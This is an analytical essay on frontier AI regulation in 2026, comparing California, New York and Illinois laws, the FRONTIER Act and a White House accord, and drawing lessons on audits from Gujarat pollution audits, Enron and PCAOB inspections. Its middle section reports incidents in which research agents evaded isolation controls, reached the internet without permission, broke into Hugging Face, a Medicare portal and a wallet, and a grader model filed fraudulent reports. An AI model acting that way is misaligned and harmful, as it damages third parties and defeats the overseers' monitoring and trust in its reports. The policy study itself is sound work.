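The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust safeguards on the model much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that attempts to keep capabilities from people who would misuse them are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer *resilience*, meaning defences that limit the damage wherever an attack comes from. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may be able to detect the fraud. On this view, the law should focus mostly on how people use AI and on strengthening the targets they might attack.

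Resilience has the large advantage of working against foreign models, stolen models and human hackers. It also moves much of the cost from developers to hospitals, utilities and governments, so a developer's support for resilience is weak evidence that resilience would be enough. The federal framework OpenAI proposed in 2026 includes a resilience strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, but it would also strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

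A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan notes that advocates of regulating use also say it leaves model developers free to experiment. But the harm in the summer of 2026 came from such experiments.

Koonin reaches a similar policy by arguing that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders but can't control the development of more capable systems. He gives three reasons why they can't control development.

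He first argues that an agreement to restrain AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a nuclear programme because it needs large plants and rare materials, but training an AI model looks from outside like any other computing, and anyone can copy the weights in seconds. Second, he argues that self-interest would undermine the agreement. States tend to keep agreements only while they sacrifice little by doing so, and AI brings military advantages that nobody wants to give up. Democracies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states might not comply at all. Finally, he argues that restraint would be unpopular. Most countries gave up little by not building nuclear weapons, whereas slowing AI means slower progress in medicine, farming and much else.

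Koonin's argument about verification seems too strong for the frontier. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, which is far from the frontier in 2026. Egan and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the United States houses about 74% of the world's computing power for AI, and that four companies alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI that year. Spending on that scale is hard to hide. Koonin's argument applies much better to developers a year or two behind the leaders, and a law that slowed only the leaders would do little about those developers.

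Whether domestic rules help also depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Domestic rules of any kind are a poor tool against a hostile state's AI programme. But if the government fears an accident at a company in California, it can require that company to take more care, largely regardless of other countries' programmes. Koonin largely accepts this. He wants developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to see, and he finds "genuine merit" in examiners who can require mitigations before a crisis. He objects that a bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, while an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. But a company could do the same in response to an expensive narrow rule.

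### OpenAI's agents as a test

The incidents of 2026 offer an unusually good test of all this, because the dates and outcomes are now largely public.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, a security team closed some of the gaps, but its leaders did not know the extent of the messaging or what it meant. OpenAI then resumed its tests. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until July 19.

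It was unclear whether the breach triggered California's reporting law because of how the law defines incidents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk among the incidents that developers must report. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts the threshold for such harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), explains that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* also mentions deliberate evasion of safeguards, which fits the agents' behaviour best and leaves room to argue that the breach was reportable.

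Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, now calls its narrowness a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A court may still find that some existing law covered the case, but its ruling would come long after the breach.

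Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wants the FRONTIER Act to prescribe containment practices, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). A rule that only required companies to isolate models during tests would probably have achieved nothing, because OpenAI already had isolation controls and the agents got around them. An auditor might well have passed the company in April. A rule against any connection that could lead to the internet would have had a better chance of working. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), so the measure is evidently practical. This supports the narrow approach, because once the company understood the danger, it could write down a specific remedy within months.

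Such a ban would have a drawback, because testers who want to know what an agent does in realistic conditions need something close to a real network. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave two models internet access in hacking tests that summer, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute responded by building new network controls and live monitoring. A legislature would have to decide how closely a test network may resemble a real one.

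A reporting rule looks even more promising in hindsight. If the law had required a company to report any unauthorised internet access by a model within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to tell officials by about the middle of June, almost a month before the breach. This assumes that the team that saw the behaviour would have recognised it as reportable, and that an official would have seen more in the report than the company did.

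The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is a harder case. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had noted the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

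California's threshold would also have excluded this incident, because nobody was injured. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, the news would have arrived by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did, and the law could have specified a monitored inbox for reports. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its discovery on August 12. Only a duty to monitor agents while they work would have done that.

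A ban on internet access during dangerous tests wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was doing ordinary research, not being tested for a dangerous capability. A legislature could have extended the ban to all internal agents, but an agent whose task is to look things up needs the internet, so the rule would have had to distinguish permitted from forbidden access in some other way.

The other cases vary a good deal:

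- **The German wiki.** A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A plain duty to notify the victim would have covered this, and it would have been easy to enforce.
- **The hospital data.** An agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after getting past its access controls. The same duty would have applied once OpenAI found out.
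- **The cryptocurrency wallet.** A model spent money from somebody else's wallet on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September. No threshold for catastrophic harm would include this, although it is the same kind of behaviour as the more serious cases.
- **The dishonest grader.** On October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. A rule would have had to anticipate that the checking system might be the one to misbehave.

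Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page as of mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. Because OpenAI selected and described these cases itself, they are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

### Dangers that nobody listed, and dangers that combine

Critics of the narrow approach say that a list always omits something, and the incidents partly support them. California's list included loss of control but left out cases that did modest damage and were signs of worse to come. Legislators required reporting only for catastrophes, which would be a sensible threshold for penalties but is an odd one for a system meant to give warning.

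Defenders can reply that a legislature should require developers to report every serious unauthorised action by a model, whatever harm followed. This is a good reply, because it gives officials no new discretion and would have covered most of the cases above once the company knew of them. But the duty would no longer be tied to one identified danger, so defenders who accept it give up some of the narrowness, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious.

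A more troubling objection is that the dangers interact, while separate rules treat them as independent. Testing for cyber skill is the obvious mitigation for cyberattack, but those tests, run with reduced safeguards, produced the summer's most serious losses of control. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Rules on weight security are usually designed to stop spies and thieves, not a model that breaks into the systems around it. A company could meet a testing requirement and a security requirement separately and still be unsafe because of how one affected the other.

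Legislators can also write rules about known interactions, for example by requiring stronger isolation for any model being tested for hacking, but this works only for the pairs people think of. Four risks make only six pairs, which is manageable, but each risk has several mitigations, and each mitigation can create new problems. For example, monitoring is the natural remedy for agents that misbehave unnoticed, but at this scale AI has to do much of it, so the proof of compliance may come from systems with the same faults as the agents they monitor. In the hospital case, a dishonest automated grader marked some of the offending responses as correct.

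Narrow rules can address harm inside the company before release more easily than critics sometimes suggest. Nolan notes that many past proposals overlooked internal use, but a narrow rule can apply before release. California's law already requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature. However, these summaries cover only what the company has thought to assess.

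Supervisors would have faced much the same problem. One part of OpenAI had seen the warning signs in late May, but in July the people responsible for the security response did not understand their significance, even though they had far better access than any official would get. An outsider with experience of several companies might have asked the right question in June. But they could not have asked anyone about most of the other incidents, because the company did not yet know they had happened.

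## What do the audit laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 require?

American legislators have mostly let developers choose their own mitigations. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, usually called a *frontier AI framework*, and to report certain incidents. The newest law and the federal proposals add an outside auditor, and they differ most in what the auditor has to decide.

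An auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan, or judge whether the plan is good enough. In the invented company from earlier, an engineer noticed in May that a model sometimes bypassed the restrictions on its computer. Suppose the company's plan requires a committee to review such reports every three months. An auditor checking compliance sees from the minutes that the committee met in June, and passes the company. An auditor judging adequacy has to ask whether three months is too long to wait when the same model is already writing the company's code. Checking compliance requires little more than the plan and the records, while judging adequacy requires an independent view of how dangerous the model is and some standard for how much danger is acceptable.

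### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, became the model for later laws and proposals. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework covering their risk thresholds, mitigations, model weight security and internal governance. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

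The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the deadlines and penalties in the state laws. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and fines it up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers and requires an internal channel for anonymous reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but stricter in places. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must keep a current filing with the state about their ownership and business, and officials can write further rules. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. That department already supervises banks and insurers, whereas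 California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies. Emergency agencies are a natural place to send warnings, but bank supervisors have more practice at questioning companies about them. New York may have come closest of the three states to creating a supervisor, although its law, like California's, does not require an outside audit.

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers, and its law, SB 315, is the only one of these state laws that does. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

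The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, lists ten topics that a framework must address. The last is the risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The invented company's framework would therefore have to cover its engineer's problem, though the company would still decide how to deal with it.

Each year the company chooses and pays an auditor, who doesn't need a license. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. Assessing the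 controls gives the auditor some room to criticize the company, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe enough.

Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may also redact the copy it gives state officials, so they have no clear right to see more of the audit than the public does. Unlike the public, officials also receive confidential incident reports within 72 hours and, normally every three months, a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

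The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large tier, and the penalty for each later one is up to $3 million. A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises monthly tests and misses one has broken the law, even though it tests more often than a company that keeps a promise to test yearly. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, since critics can compare them and a company must publicly justify any material change. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

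Few developers could avoid these laws by staying out of the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework, even without action by Congress.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier AI provisions would have required every large frontier developer to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private auditor with a government licence issued by CAISI's director. Twice a year, the auditor would have assessed whether the company complied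 with the law and whether its risk mitigation was adequate. These provisions would have expired after three years, as would the draft's ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. They kept the licensed verifiers but changed who would need one and who would license them. They also dropped the draft's whistleblower section and expiry dates.

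The text in the U.S. House of Representatives divides companies into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
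- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They need a licensed verifier as well.

Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, defends this design in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, saying that it covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. The spending test resembles the one that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company has to meet the computing test too, so one that reached dangerous capabilities with little computing power would not be covered, however much it spent. The computing test counts reinforcement learning and other later training, but the definition does not mention the computing power a model uses while answering, so it addresses only part of the problem that o1 exposed. Officials could raise the thresholds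 by regulation but could not lower them. This is a strange choice if training becomes more efficient, because models that present catastrophic risk may then need less computing power.

#### What the verifier would see and judge

The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate, both for models used internally and for those released. It would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send another report within seven days. Officials could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

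Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, and would include any corrections the verifier considers necessary. The company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that answer. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company would have to send the government its own account, including the verifier's opinion.

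The bill sets fines for a company that fails to answer, but no specific fine for one that answers and then declines to make a correction. It leaves officials to write regulations on when correction becomes mandatory. Until then, a company could probably ignore a recommendation unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order. Its refusal would be fairly public, however, because it must publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

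A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and the company had failed to correct it. The licence matters because it would shield a verifier from nearly all lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe. They could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

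#### Emergency orders and incident reports

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. DLA Piper's summary of the June draft mentions no power to suspend, only a duty to refer imminent risks to the Attorney General.

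The same section would limit the government. It would provide the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any other attempt in court. The section should therefore appeal both to people who fear arbitrary intervention and to those who want a way to stop a dangerous model.

The bill's reporting rule would suit the incidents of 2026 better than the state laws do. Companies would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the June draft, and would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. A company could still argue that the behaviour OpenAI's team saw in late May was not a loss of control, because the bill does not define the term.

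OpenAI had noted the breach of the Australian Medicare portal internally by August 12. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required the company to tell the Commerce Department by about August 15, almost four weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, so Australia would have depended on American officials to pass the news on.

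#### State laws under the bill

The June draft's ban on state laws was broad and temporary. The introduced bill would permanently stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for the federal penalties. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect minors.

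The ban on state incident reporting laws applies to AI models of any size, while the federal duty applies only to those above the computing threshold. A state therefore could not require the developer of a small but dangerous biology model to report safety failures, and no federal rule in the bill would require it either.

The bill might also leave developers with no specific duty to report incidents to anyone for up to six months. It does not delay the ban, so the ban would presumably take effect on enactment, but officials would have 180 days to set up the federal channel for incident reports. A court might avoid this gap by reading the ban on "new substantive obligations" as exempting laws already in force, but that reading would defeat the sponsors' stated aim.

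Adequacy checks would take even longer. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, officials would have until about the end of June to write the licensing rules. If they then licensed the first verifier at the end of 2027, the largest companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until mid-2029. The yearly compliance audits could begin in January 2028, the same month as in Illinois.

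None of this looks imminent. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. At the end of that month, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The White House Accord

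The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

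The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it.

The accord originally had no dates either. On December 3, the White House announced several after its task force met the companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors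 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards. They could use that month to help design the controls, but they would then be auditing some of their own work. The standards are also internal, so each company can decide how demanding to make them. An auditor who tests whether the controls work does more than one who only reads the minutes, but a control can work as designed and still be too weak.

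The accord's main advantage is speed, since six companies will have outside auditors a full year before Illinois requires any if they keep to the dates. Its main disadvantage is that a company can miss every date without penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had also told the companies to report incidents.

### The six measures compared

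| Measure | Who it covers | Outside check | What the checker decides | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | – | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | None required | – | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed December 2025 |
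| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same | Yearly audit from 2028 | Whether the company meets the act's requirements and follows its own plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; more duties for large ones | Licensed verifier twice a year | Compliance and adequacy | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day | Draft only; sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act instead |
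| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verifier at least every six months for very large ones | Auditor: whether the company follows its plan. Verifier: whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee at last record |
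| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditor in place by December 31, 2026 | Whether the company's controls work | No fixed deadline | None | Voluntary |

Because the FRONTIER Act's fines accrue daily, a very large developer that refused for a year to hire a verifier could owe up to $365 million, while Illinois might collect only $1 million from a company that skipped its first audit. But the Future of Privacy Forum cautions that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine per day, so a court might allow more.

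### By what standard would a verifier judge?

Only the two federal texts would have someone outside the company judge whether its plan is adequate. This is attractive because a compliance audit can pass a company with a poor plan. But some risks, especially loss of control, have no accepted test, and for those the verifier would have to rely on the FRONTIER Act's general comparison of a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

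This standard gives little guidance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by that much when estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

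Because the standard compares total benefits with total risk, a very useful model could also pass even if its developer had left out a cheap and effective safeguard. It would make more sense for verifiers to ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost. That is also easier to answer, since a verifier can often tell that a safeguard would help without knowing the total risk. The Under Secretary might be able to steer verifiers toward this question through the regulations on how they carry out assessments.

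The bill would give officials considerable discretion in approving the verifiers' methods, ordering extra assessments and, in an emergency, suspending a model. This is close to supervision as defined earlier, except that private firms would do most of the examining. Illinois would leave most of the discretion to the companies and hardly any to its officials.

The bill's yearly compliance audit for large developers also differs from the one in Illinois because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every framework and review them at least once a year. If experts came to agree on how to isolate agents during tests, for example, the Under Secretary could add that practice to the minimum, and an ordinary auditor could then check it. The yearly review would also supply the fixed date that Schuett and colleagues' path from principles to rules lacks. Officials would have to decide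 whether to tighten the requirements, though they could choose not to.

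## Can outside audits be relied on?

A narrow rule only works if somebody checks that companies follow it. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord all leave most of the checking to outside auditors whom the companies hire, so the case for narrow rules depends largely on how well such auditors perform.

An audit needs three things to be useful. The auditor has to be independent of the company, because an auditor who could lose money or future work over an unwelcome finding may keep quiet about it. The auditor also needs access to the records, systems and staff where a problem would show up, and may never find the problem without it. Finally, there has to be an agreed standard to judge the findings against. Without one, the company can respond to a reported fault by hiring another expert who says that it doesn't matter.

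AI audits are too new to have much of a record, but audits of pollution and company accounts have a long one, which is especially informative about auditors' independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and files a report with the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

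In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for audits by private firms in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

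The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the first group, which could no longer choose their own. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

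Late in the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still audited under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

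The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at their other plants. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) This comparison leaves out plants that were also in a parallel experiment with extra government inspections. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it seems to have come mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

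This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives matter, but some auditors apparently went on lying, since 39% of their particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

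The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Better audits would probably do less where the authorities rarely act on the findings.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had detailed professional standards to follow and could see far more than the public, but it had approved Enron's accounts. Enron had sold assets to partnerships that it dealt with closely, and it bought back the assets from five of seven such sales, sometimes within months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, transactions with the partnerships inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion.

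A committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities and had not told the board about its concerns over how Enron controlled these deals. Andersen replied that Enron's leaders were trying to shift the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). That complaint is reasonable, since the report came from Enron's own board, but the Los Angeles Times described an internal Andersen e-mail suggesting that the firm was already worried about Enron's disclosures months before the collapse. If so, Andersen had noticed at least part of the problem and did not press it hard enough.

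Andersen also did extensive consulting for Enron, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether this had compromised its independence. One case isn't enough to show whether the consulting income kept Andersen from speaking up. The Gujarat experiment makes that explanation more plausible, because it found the same pattern in a setting where researchers could test the cause.

After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies, and limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. These reforms added re-checks, which are only part of what the Gujarat experiment tried, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

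PCAOB inspectors select some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when issuing it. According to the PCAOB, 46% of the selected audits across all inspected firms fell short in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the six largest firms generally do better and that their results have improved quickly.

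| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages overstate how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors mostly select audits that look risky. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random. All eight deficient audits were among the 48. In a deficient audit, the auditor did not do enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, but they may have been. Inspectors often can't tell either, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not its books. The engineering colleges in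 Gujarat could check the auditors' results because they measured the pollution themselves.

The improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Kramer calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for the Big Four, and puts the probability that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at about 1 in 14,000. By the time the results came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced nearly all of its board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient, but admits this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

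The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). Regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, so a worldwide improvement cannot explain the American figures (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, 2026). However, American inspectors were still finding many faults elsewhere, criticising 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

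Outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditors have improved or the inspectors have become more lenient. Critics of supervision worry about regulatory capture, but it can also affect a system of private audits, through the officials who license and inspect the auditors.

### Who would audit an AI developer?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such audits could work for AI. Several of its authors have a professional interest in the subject because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, but they are frank about how little current assessments can establish.

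Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent because there are so few clients. A common benchmark in other fields is that an audit firm should earn no more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. If a single firm audited all six signatories of the White House Accord for equal fees and did no other work, each would provide about 17% of its income. The firm would need clients outside frontier AI, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit. Many people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because a complete ban could leave too few qualified people.

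The accord doesn't address any of this. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors. But the accord does leave those questions open, and the companies have only until December 31 to hire their auditors.

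Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in June 2026 that there was no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI. A full audit needs people who can test models, break into computer networks, assess biological risks and notice when a company's decisions depart from its written procedures. No single organisation is likely to have all these skills. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists as subcontractors, and suggest training academic researchers to enlarge the pool.

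The institute raises the option of having government staff do the assessments instead. Governments tend to license private assessors when officials can't handle all the assessments themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on the companies for fees and would work closer to the classified information that some tests require. But the government would still have to recruit from the companies it assesses, which pay much more. Assessment by officials could remain narrow if they only checked compliance with fixed requirements.

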